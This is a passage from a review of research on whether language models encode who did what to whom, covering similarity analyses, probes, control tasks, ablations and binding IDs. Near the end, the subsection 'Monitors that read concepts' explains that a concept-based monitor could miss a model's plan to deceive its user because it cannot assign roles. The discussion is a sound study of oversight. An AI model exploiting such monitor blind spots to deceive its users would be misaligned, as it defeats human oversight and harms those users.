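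Reversing the roles in an odd sentence isn't enough to show that language models don't understand what they read, because careful readers do it too. Stronger evidence for that view is that people extended the new verb "blorked" to the passive without needing a meaning for it, while the small models didn't. People also give weight to roles when they judge how similar two sentences are, as Denning and colleagues found, while the models' sentence vectors mostly reflected syntax. Still, these results suggest that the models had some grammar but used it too weakly. BERT's predictions responded to the swap in the waitress sentence, and its higher layers distinguished an onion that chops from one that gets chopped.

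### Newer models under load

Tests of newer models often use questions instead of probabilities. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "the bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. They also mixed sums into the sentences, with one number or symbol between each pair of adjacent words. In one condition the model could ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them before answering.

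GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences in four of the six constructions when it also had to solve sums. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally lost accuracy when sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them, so the jumbled text may have been their main problem.

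GPT-4o often failed on passives such as "the bartender was blended by the cocktail". Without the small words, this becomes "bartender blended cocktail", which describes a sensible event in the usual English order. GPT-4o made fewer such errors on implausible actives, where word order and common sense disagree. Emura and Sugawara conclude that under load the models rely on the order of the main words and on world knowledge. Part of the effect may be a bias towards "yes", since errors were more common when the right answer was "no".

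Fourteen people who did the easiest version of the task showed a similar but milder trend. They got 95% of the plausible sentences and 92% of the implausible ones right when they had no sums to solve. With sums, they got 82% and 75% right.

The high scores without sums are partly a result of selection, because Emura and Sugawara dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80%. This removed the double-object construction for all seven models. People often reinterpret sentences with that construction, such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter".

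Models also struggle, as people do, with sentences that invite a wrong first reading, such as "while the woman dressed the baby slept", where the woman dressed herself. In Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant's *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% on questions about such sentences and easier versions of them. The larger and stronger models matched the human pattern of errors more closely than the small ones did.

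## Comparing how models represent whole sentences

A model's predictions about a waitress and a customer depend on its knowledge of restaurants as well as on the sentence's structure. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the model's internal vectors, which requires no question and no prediction. In representational similarity analysis, they take one vector per sentence and measure how closely the vectors of two sentences point in the same direction:

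cosine(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a model's vectors mainly reflect who did what to whom, an active sentence should be closer to its passive version than to a version with agent and patient swapped.

### The lawyer and the author

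Denning and colleagues started with 94 active sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and wrote four variants of each:

| Variant | Sentence | Same roles as the base | Same construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No |
| Swapped | The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes |
| All changed | The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No |

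The comparison covered BERT, the small version of GPT-2, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion parameters). BERT's sentence vector came from the marker before the first word, while the other models' came from the final full stop.

In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the base sentence than the passive was. Denning and colleagues estimate that this is true of 95% to 100% of such sentence sets in BERT and 77% to 91% in Llama 2, with the other two models in between. These figures are for the last layer, but the main result held across layers.

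People showed the opposite pattern, rating the passive as more similar to the base than the swapped sentence was. The team asked 117 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, and mixed in unrelated pairs to hide the study's purpose. Ratings of the passive and the synonyms didn't differ detectably, and neither did ratings of the two variants with swapped roles, so the ratings depended mostly on the roles.

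Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' vectors more than roles do. However, word counts alone rank the variants in the same order as all four models did. If we represent each sentence by its word counts, the cosine with the base is 1.00 for the swapped sentence, 0.88 for the passive, 0.57 for the synonyms and 0.50 for the variant with everything changed. The swapped sentence comes first because it has the same words as the base, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by". So the experiment shows that roles had less influence than wording and construction together, but it can't separate the effect of wording from that of construction.

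Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a similar problem in software that uses cosines to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain participants and one to administer it to them had a cosine of 0.96. People can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but often change most of the words when paraphrasing it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. This suggests that a cosine can reflect meaning once the wording is matched, though Frias tested only ten pairs per condition.

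### Twelve constructions for one event

The second experiment by Denning and colleagues matches the wording much better. It has 50 sets of sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". The study calls the recipient the patient. Each set uses 12 constructions, and each construction appears twice, once with each person as the giver, which makes 1,200 sentences in total. The constructions vary in whether they are active or passive, whether they use the form "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and whether they have an opening like "it was the man who". For any two different constructions, the same-role and opposite-role pairs now contain the same words.

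When two sentences differed in none of these features, all four models placed opposite-role pairs closer together than same-role pairs. But the comparison was uneven, because in each set 12 of the 22 opposite-role pairs consist of two sentences with exactly the same construction. None of the ten same-role pairs do, since two sentences with the same roles, words and construction would be identical.

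When the sentences differed in one feature, three of the models placed same-role pairs closer together. Their vectors may reflect roles, but the order in which the two people appear could also explain this result. The man comes first in both "the man gave the woman the milk" and "the man gave the milk to the woman". In the passive "the woman was given the milk by the man", the roles are the same but the woman comes first. The second column below gives the number of pairs of constructions in which sentences with the same roles also mention the two people in the same order. The other columns show which pairs the models placed closer together.

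| Features that differ | Same roles, same order | GPT-2 | Llama 2 and Persimmon | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17 of 28 | Same roles | Same roles | No difference |
| Two | 9 of 25 | Opposite roles | No difference | No difference |
| Three | 1 of 8 | Opposite roles | No difference | No difference |

Where same-role sentence pairs usually mention the two people in the same order, GPT-2 placed them closer together than opposite-role pairs, and this reversed where the order usually differs. A model whose vectors reflected only which person came first would produce the same pattern. Llama 2 and Persimmon fit this explanation less well because they showed no reversal.

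People rated same-role pairs as more similar whether the sentences differed in one, two or three features. Word order can't explain this, since many of the pairs with two or three differences matched an active sentence with a passive one.

### Looking for roles in part of the vector

Roles might affect only a few of the hidden units, the individual numbers in a vector. A cosine over all the units could miss this, so Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, which can give some units more weight than others. They subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained each classifier to predict from the difference whether the two sentences had the same roles. They then tested each classifier on two constructions it had not been trained on.

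Most classifiers scored below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best results came from GPT-2's fifth layer, averaging about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the team held out, and it was at chance or worse in nearly 35% of the tests. The 32% came from a test that paired a simple passive with an active sentence beginning "it was". A score that far below chance suggests that the classifier had learned a pattern that reversed in the new constructions, possibly the order of the two people.

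A low score here is weak evidence that the roles are missing, because deciding whether two sentences match is harder than naming the giver in one. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 when the roles match and either 2 or −2 when they are reversed, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it can't put 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other. If the two held-out constructions always come in the same order, the classifier could get at most three of the four pairs in a set right, even though the number identifies the giver perfectly.

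One test reached 99.5%, so the study must have ordered its pairs in a way that avoided at least some of this problem, or used something other than plain subtraction. A classifier that just identified the giver would have avoided it entirely.

### An attention head that distinguishes agent from patient

Attention heads gave a clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues recorded ten attention weights per sentence, between the giver, the recipient, the verb and the thing given. They joined the weights for two sentences into one list and trained a classifier to decide whether the roles matched. Several heads did well, and the best, head 5 in layer 11, was 79% accurate. Its accuracy stayed between 78% and 80% regardless of how many syntactic features differed between the two sentences, so the head seems to depend little on the construction.

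In this head, the verb and the object being transferred both attend more to the agent than to the patient. The patient also attends more to the agent than the agent does to the patient. In "the woman was given the milk by the man", "given", "milk" and "woman" would therefore tend to attend to "man", although it comes last. The pattern held in most of the constructions.

A head computes its weights from the word vectors, so this result means that the vectors entering layer 11 must already contain something that distinguishes the giver from the recipient, despite the poor classifier scores. This fits the earlier finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues that probes on BERT's word vectors can distinguish subjects from objects. The information may be easier to find at the individual words than at the marker that stands for the whole sentence.

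Denning and colleagues' comparison of the head's 79% with a human figure of 70.3% doesn't show that BERT's head identifies roles better than people do, because the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of participants who gave the same-role pair a higher similarity rating than the opposite-role pair, for sentences differing in one or two features. A participant might rate two sentences about a man, a woman and some milk as very similar while knowing exactly who got the milk in each. The classifier was trained on 9,000 labelled pairs specifically to separate the roles.

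The team restricted this analysis to BERT because the other three models are one-directional. Their heads can't attend forward from "given" to "man", but they could attend back from "man" to "given", so these models may have role-sensitive heads with a different pattern.

The study didn't disable the head or change its output, so it doesn't show whether BERT uses the head's information. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, disabling neurons associated with agents reduced performance on that role by 9.4%, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect.

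### Weak information and missing information

Even with perfect measurements, a vector can contain complete information about roles and still fail the cosine test. Imagine that each sentence vector has three separate parts, for words, construction and roles, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its squared length. If each part is either identical in two sentences or at right angles, the cosine is the total share of the parts that match:

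cosine with the passive = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

cosine with the swapped sentence = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

The swapped sentence is closer, as in the first experiment, but a later layer could still recover the roles without error from the remaining 10%. The cosine measures how much of the vector depends on roles, which is weak evidence of whether the model can use them.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard, and did so perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for only about 5%. In comparisons with other networks, it looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. The network was not a language model, but the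 result shows that a similarity comparison can largely miss something a network computes reliably.

Roles could be the hard feature in a sentence, since they depend on a combination of word order, verb form and small words like "by". Denning and colleagues conclude that the models can extract roles, but that this information influences their vectors less than it influences human judgements. The comparison with human judgements is difficult to test because a similarity rating and a cosine are different kinds of measurement. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found that probes on the final token of newer models can read roles almost perfectly for familiar pairs of nouns but fail on new pairs.

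### The choice of vector

A cosine can also be misleading if a few numbers in the vectors are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 stores such numbers at the first full stop in a text, which is the token the Denning study used. These numbers are thousands of times larger than a typical number in the same layer and nearly constant across texts. If two vectors share a value of 800 and their other 4,095 numbers are about 0.5 in size, the cosine is above 0.99 even if the others are unrelated.

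Denning and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting each unit's average over a large set of sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. The huge values also shrink in the last few layers, and the main results come from the last layer. So the huge values probably don't explain the Llama 2 results. The problem is also specific to certain models. GPT-2 has huge values only at the first token, and *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B doesn't have them at full stops.

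Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, recovered the subject, verb and object of simple active sentences from the full stop's vector in three newer models. Denning and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of all the words and, in BERT, using the vector at the verb, and got much the same results.

Two vectors for the same sentence can have a low cosine similarity and still contain much the same linguistic information. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared such vectors in four models related to BERT. In two of them, DeBERTa and Electra, the vector at the opening marker was almost at right angles to the average of the word vectors, yet the two performed about equally well on a range of language tasks. In a version of RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but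 their performance differed a lot. These comparisons were between vectors for the same sentence, not between two sentences, so they don't refute the Denning results.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Denning and colleagues first presented the work in 2024, and the newest models they tested date from 2023. Persimmon represented roles no better than GPT-2, despite having nearly 70 times as many parameters, but four models of different designs can't establish a trend. None of the four had been fine-tuned, so the results may not carry over to current models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and reason.

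### When closeness by construction counts as success

In an earlier study, *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) also found that sentence vectors reflect constructions, but treated this as a sign that models capture meaning. They adapted an experiment in which people sorted 16 sentences, which combined four verbs with four constructions, into four piles by overall meaning. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" shares a verb with "Pat threw the keys onto the roof", and a construction with "Jennifer sliced Terry an apple", which also describes a transfer. On average, people's piles matched the constructions more closely than the verbs.

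Li and colleagues averaged the word vectors in each sentence and grouped the sentences by distance. They used RoBERTa and smaller versions of it trained on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The model trained on the least text grouped sentences mainly by verb. The others grouped them more by construction, and this tendency strengthened as the amount of training text grew. Learners of English show a similar change. In one of the human studies, Chinese beginners sorted sentences mainly by verb, while advanced learners sorted them mainly by construction.

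The two studies agree about what the vectors reflect, but only the one comparing active and passive sentences can separate form from meaning. In the sorting task, each construction has its own kind of meaning and its own visible form, so a model could do just as well by grouping sentences by form alone. An active sentence and its passive describe the same event in different forms, and the models' vectors were closer for sentences that shared a form.

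## Training a probe to read a word's role

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can miss information about roles that takes up only a small part of them. A probe can still find that information because it is trained to ignore whatever doesn't help predict the role. Fitting a probe is easy, and most of the work is ruling out other reasons for a high score.

### Choosing a token and a layer

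The natural place to look for the tiger's role is the vector at the word "tiger". This works in BERT. A one-directional model, however, computes the same vector there for "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther", so a probe can only guess. If the tiger comes first in half of the sentences, even a perfect probe scores only

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%

Reading the vector at a later token, such as the full stop, avoids this limit because the model has by then processed the whole sentence. But that one vector has to represent both animals. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) solved this by ending each text with a question that listed everyone in it, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and reading the vectors at the repeated names.

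Researchers usually train one probe per layer and pick the one that does best on sentences set aside for that choice. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that BERT processes roles after parsing the grammar and before resolving pronouns. Diego-Simón and colleagues got their best results in Llama 3 8B around layers 12 to 15 of 32.

### Fitting the probe and holding things out

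To fit the weights w and the constant b of a linear probe, Dawlah and colleagues label agents +1 and patients −1, and minimize

sum of (w · h + b − label)² + λ|w|²

The last term, in which λ is a constant, discourages large weights. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in their study, represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so without this term a linear probe trained on 2,400 sentences could match nearly any set of labels, including random ones.

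The score therefore has to come from new sentences. If their nouns appeared in training, the probe may have learned a separate rule for each noun, and if their constructions did, it may be responding to "by" or to word order. In a strict test, the probe has to find the agent in sentences whose nouns and construction were both absent from training.

### Untrained networks and control tasks

A network with random weights also mixes the words of a sentence together, and a probe can sometimes extract a lot from the result. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives an example from part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on the second layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 96.3% accurate on a network with the same word vectors but random weights above them. Training those weights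 seems to have added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probes were recognizing individual words and remembering their usual labels. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing words. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

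Selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on ELMo depended less on memorized words. Selectivity also helps in choosing a probe. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so adding the hidden layer almost entirely improved memorization.

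The control needs adapting for agents and patients. If each noun is agent and patient equally often, memorizing a noun's usual role doesn't help, but a probe could still learn a separate rule for each noun. A suitable control would be to toss a coin for each noun and, on tails, swap its "agent" and "patient" labels wherever it appears. A probe that learns a separate rule for each noun should do as well on these labels as on the true ones, while a probe that relies on one shared marker for agents should do worse.

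Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model, so the score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, overstates what high selectivity shows by taking it as a sign that the vectors encode the property. On simple active sentences, a probe that only detects the first noun would score 100% on roles and 50% on random labels, a selectivity of about 50 points.

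### Roles in ordinary text

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, developed a method called edge probing. The probe takes the vectors for a verb and one of its arguments, such as "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John", and predicts the role that links them. It has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must already be in those vectors.

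The probe reached an F1 of 94.6 on core roles such as ARG0 and ARG1 when given vectors from the large version of BERT, compared with 76.3 when given BERT's word vectors without context. For other roles, such as purpose and cause, context raised the score only from 76.9 to 86.9.

The high baseline fits the idea that word meanings usually reveal who did what. Much of the remaining gain may come from nearby words. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probe plain word vectors plus the two words on either side, it reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles. In a passive sentence, those nearby words often include "by". So these scores show that BERT's vectors contain a lot of information related to roles, but they don't show that the vectors represent roles independently of particular words and constructions.

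Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, looked at the verb instead. Their probe had to predict which roles appear with it, for example an ARG0 and an ARG1. These are the F1 scores for BERT:

| Vectors the probe reads | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| From an untrained network | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Word vectors without context | 75.1 | 76.3 |
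| Weighted average of all layers | 85.7 | 89.4 |

The untrained network scores so high because most verbs have an ARG0 or an ARG1, so a probe can guess those roles. The probe's hidden layer added 3.7 points for BERT and 3.1 for the untrained network, so most of that gain came from the probe, as Conia and Navigli also conclude.

The probe learned little that applied to predicates in general. Nouns such as "writer" also have roles, and a probe trained on verbs scored 63.3 on such nouns, less than the 68.5 scored by a probe trained on nouns with an untrained network. The task also can't show whether BERT knows who did what, because "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" have the same set of roles. Conia and Navigli still used the results to redesign a role-labelling system, which raised its F1 from 91.7 to 92.8 with the large version of BERT.

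### Four models trained from scratch

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi studied whether the roles come from pretraining or from the later training on labelled examples. They trained four small models, with between 0.4 and 57 million parameters excluding word vectors, on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia.

The test uses everyday questions to check roles. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model has to mark where the answer starts and ends. The question comes before the sentence so that a one-directional model can use it at each word of the sentence. F1 measures the overlap between the marked words and the right answer.

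Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions. They froze the layers of the pretrained model and trained a probe on top, did the same with an untrained model, and fine-tuned the whole pretrained model. They then computed an emergence score:

E = (frozen − untrained) / (fully fine-tuned − untrained)

| | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
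| Frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Emergence score | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For the largest model, the score is 18.6 / 39.7, or 0.47, so about half of the fine-tuned model's improvement over the untrained baseline is available without changing the model's layers. Pretraining helps larger models identify roles more, with its benefit growing from about 12 points to 19. The score still falls with size because the benefit of fine-tuning grows faster, from 8 points to 21.

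Griffiths and Musolesi froze the models' layers but not the word vectors that feed into them. They wanted the models to adapt to the marker between the question and the sentence, which the models had never seen used that way. But the result is far from a simple probe, because the word vectors contain over 23 million adjustable numbers in the largest model, and in the smallest they outnumber the weights in the layers by about ten to one.

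In a stricter version, they froze every word vector except the separator's. The advantage over an untrained model shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and disappeared in the two smallest. A single adjustable vector may be too little for a small model to adapt to the format, so the strict version could understate what the models encode. In separate tests without this adaptation, probes on the models' layers scored about 10 points higher than probes on the word vectors, which suggests that the layers add something. But the sentences come from ordinary text, so part of that gain could be general help with finding answers.

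### Removing the agent neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for neurons whose activity was related to particular roles. They set the weights of the "agent neurons" to zero, fine-tuned the model and measured F1 on questions about agents. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they removed the neurons after training the probe and didn't retrain anything.

| Model | Parameters | Change in F1 on agent questions |
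|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.4 million | −2.9 |
| Their own | 3.2 million | −1.9 |
| Their own | 18.9 million | +1.9 |
| Their own | 56.7 million | +14.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 |

Removing the neurons hurt the smaller of their own models and helped the larger ones. They suggest that the larger models have redundant agent neurons that interfere with each other. In GPT-2 and Pythia, removing the neurons did less harm as model size increased, but it did not clearly help, since the +0.5 is well within the margin of error.

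The 14.4-point gain is hard to trust. It comes from a single training run, and the score rose only from 9.6 to 24.0, while the fully fine-tuned model scored 65.8 on the whole test. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the low starting scores to having fewer questions per role, but a smaller sample would make scores noisier, not consistently lower. There is better evidence that a handful of neurons matters less in larger models, probably because these models spread the information more widely.

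### Near-perfect probes on newer models

Dawlah and colleagues tested much larger models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last is instruction-tuned. They used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four families of constructions, including actives and passives. Each target noun appeared as both agent and patient, and in both positions.

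They wanted to know whether roles are present in the part of a model's vector that people can read as words. A recent method called the J-lens finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that word. Dawlah and colleagues approximated each vector with up to 16 of these directions and called the result J-space. They then trained probes on J-space, on what was left over, and on a random part of the vector with the same number of dimensions. These are the accuracies at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.5:

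| Model | Full residual stream | J-space | Everything outside J-space | Random part of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.587 | 0.984 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.573 | 0.949 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.574 | 0.974 | 0.590 |

A probe trained on the full vector distinguishes the roles almost perfectly, and removing J-space makes little difference. A probe trained on J-space alone does slightly worse than one trained on a random part of the vector. More flexible probes didn't change these results. The words the lens picked out in Gemma-3-27B-IT included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", which describe the grammar but not either person's role.

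The models' own answers were less reliable than the probes. When asked to complete an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?", Qwen3.6-27B named the right person 79% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Gemma-3-27B-IT 99%. If Qwen's probe and its answers were tested on the same sentences, the probe was right and the answer wrong on at least a fifth of them, so probes might help catch errors.

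Some of the sentences also favour one answer. One model put 99% probability on the doctor for "The doctor treated the lawyer", but for "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" it put 73% on the lawyer and 27% on the doctor. Doctors usually do the treating, so a verb like "helped" would make a fairer test.

### Steering and ablation

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried pushing the vector at a noun in a direction that should make the model treat it as the agent. They measured the effect in log-odds:

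log-odds = ln(P(doctor) / P(lawyer))

In Gemma-3-12B, a push towards "agent" raised the log-odds of the chosen noun by 0.94, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. A push towards "patient" lowered the log-odds by 0.99, and a random push had almost no effect. These results aren't surprising, because the team had found the direction by calculating which changes to the vector favour that noun as the answer.

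To separate a change of role from a general preference for saying "doctor", they compared sentences in which the doctor acted with sentences in which the doctor was acted on. They expected a real change of role to shrink the difference between the two. The difference shrank no more than it did when they pushed in a direction fitted to someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef.

This null result is weak for two reasons. First, the comparison assumes that a push towards "agent" has less effect on a noun that is already the agent. If the push added the same amount to the log-odds in both sentences, the difference would stay the same even if the direction encoded the role. Second, the editing method failed a check of its strength. Swapping one person's J-space component for another's should have changed the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, but the change was below 0.005 in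 all three models. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak.

They got a clearer result by deleting the ten most active J-space directions at the noun. The table gives accuracy on agent questions before and after the deletion. The last two columns give the role-specific loss, which is the share of its usual margin the model lost on role questions minus the share it lost on questions about people's professions.

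| Model | Before | After | Role-specific loss | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the deletion made answers about roles less accurate, while accuracy on the profession questions stayed at 92%. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. The same deletion at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any of the models.

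Dawlah and colleagues report damage specific to roles in only one of the three models. The loss in Gemma-3-12B was almost as large, but they set that result aside because the model's accuracy on the profession questions also fell and the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult, so the result is unclear rather than negative. J-space can therefore matter for answering questions about roles even where a probe can't read the roles from it. Perhaps the model needs the noun's J-space component to connect the person to a role stored elsewhere in the vector.

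### New nouns

The probes that scored 0.975 to 0.989 were tested on the same pairs of nouns they had trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283. This is well below chance, and reversing every answer would have given 0.717.

The test can't show that the models lack a general notion of an agent and have only separate ones for doctors, teachers and drivers. The probe has to give the role of one chosen noun, but the vector at the end of the sentence covers both nouns. The probe can learn that the question is always about the doctor in a familiar pair, but with a new pair, nothing in the vector shows whether the question is about the driver or the passenger.

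Smolensky's tensor products make the problem concrete. Suppose the final vector were exactly

doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient

with the same agent vector for every noun. A probe could identify the doctor's role by giving positive weight to doctor ⊗ agent and negative weight to doctor ⊗ patient. If the word vectors are at right angles, neither of these occurs in a sentence about a driver and a passenger, so the probe could only guess. The representation would have a perfectly general agent role, and the probe would still fail on new nouns.

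Real word vectors overlap, so accuracy can be above or below chance. If "driver" resembled "nurse" more than "doctor", the probe would tend to get the driver's role backwards. Dawlah and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the test's setup, because it occurred for every part of the vector. J-space scored 0.320 in all three models, which would be unlikely if the score depended mainly on how each model represents roles.

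At the noun itself, where it is clear whose role the probe should read, probes on the full vector scored between 0.594 and 0.644 on new pairs. These scores are well below 0.989, but all three models are one-directional, so at the noun they have processed only the words up to that point. If the other constructions also begin the same way for both roles, as actives and passives do, the best possible score is about 0.75. In that case, the probes achieved about two-fifths to three-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

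In Qwen3.6-27B, a probe on a random 16-dimensional part of the vector scored 0.713, while a probe on the full vector scored 0.594. The full-vector probe may have overfitted, because it had only two training pairs and more dimensions from which to learn details of the training nouns.

So some information about roles carries over to new nouns, but this doesn't show that the model represents an abstract agent role. The constructions were familiar, and a probe could do well on many of the sentences by detecting "by" just before the noun. Dawlah and colleagues didn't test new nouns and new constructions together.

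Two other studies give some support to a more general role. Zhang and McCoy approximated the vectors at the full stop with a tensor product that used one vector per word and one per role. Probes calculated directly from this approximation largely matched the accuracy of trained probes, so the same vector for "actor" worked whether the actor was the subject or the object. The approximation also worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out when fitting it. However, all the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the roles could just as well be positions in the sentence.

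Diego-Simón and colleagues used more varied texts, such as "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher", with the order of the sentences and the choice of active or passive varied at random. Their probe applies a linear map B to the difference between two people's vectors:

δ = B(h₁ − h₂)

They trained the probe so that the length of δ shows how closely two people are related in the text, and its direction shows the type of relation and who is the agent. The probe's performance fell modestly with new wordings for the relations and much more with new names, but it stayed well above the level of an untrained network. Adding two people to the text cut the score for the type of relation by more than half.

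These results suggest that the models' representations of roles are partly general and partly specific to the words involved. This also resolves most of the conflict with Denning and colleagues, whose weak classifiers had to compare whole sentences in constructions they hadn't been trained on. A probe has a much easier task if it only has to recognize whether the doctor is helping the nurse, using words it saw in training.

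### Monitors that read concepts

The difference between J-space and the full vector matters for AI safety. Some researchers hope to monitor a model by translating its internal vectors into words before it acts. A plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model, but only the first is a threat from the model. A monitor that lists "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" would raise the same alarm for both.

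Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on J-space would miss a role assignment that the model represents. Their probe results support this for the sentences they tested. A probe on the full vector could do better. Its trouble with new nouns may matter less for a monitor, because the developers know in advance that they care about the model and the user, and could train the probe on that pair. The probe would still need testing on a model's own plans, since all the sentences in the study described other people's actions.

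## How models mark which attribute belongs to which object

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain information about who did what, but not how the model keeps the pairings separate. In "The square is green. The circle is blue", the model has to connect "green" to "square" and not to "circle". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models do this with tags, which they call binding IDs. In their account, the model adds one tag to the vectors at "square" and "green", and another to the vectors at "circle" and "blue". To answer a question about the green shape, it finds the shape with the same tag as "green".

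### Content plus a tag

For the k-th pair in a text, the hypothesis is:

vector at the object = f(object) + b(k)

vector at the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

Here f and g give the content, which depends only on the word, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags, which depend only on the pair. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as belonging together.

Unlike Smolensky's tensor product, adding a tag doesn't give a vector more dimensions. The tags also stay separate, because the model never sums the whole sentence into a single vector.

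If the formula is right, content and tag should be independent. Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They replaced the vectors at "France" with those from the same place in another text, where the country was, for example, Japan. The model should then place Alice in Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok, and the results followed this pattern. When they replaced the vectors at both the person and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person and showed no clear preference when asked about Alice.

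The second prediction is that a vector's position should matter little once the vector has its tag. LLaMA and Pythia, the two model families in the study, take position into account inside the attention step and don't store it in the residual stream, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. When they gradually shifted the positions of the two names until the names had traded places, the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because whichever country came later became somewhat more likely as an answer to any question. They treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

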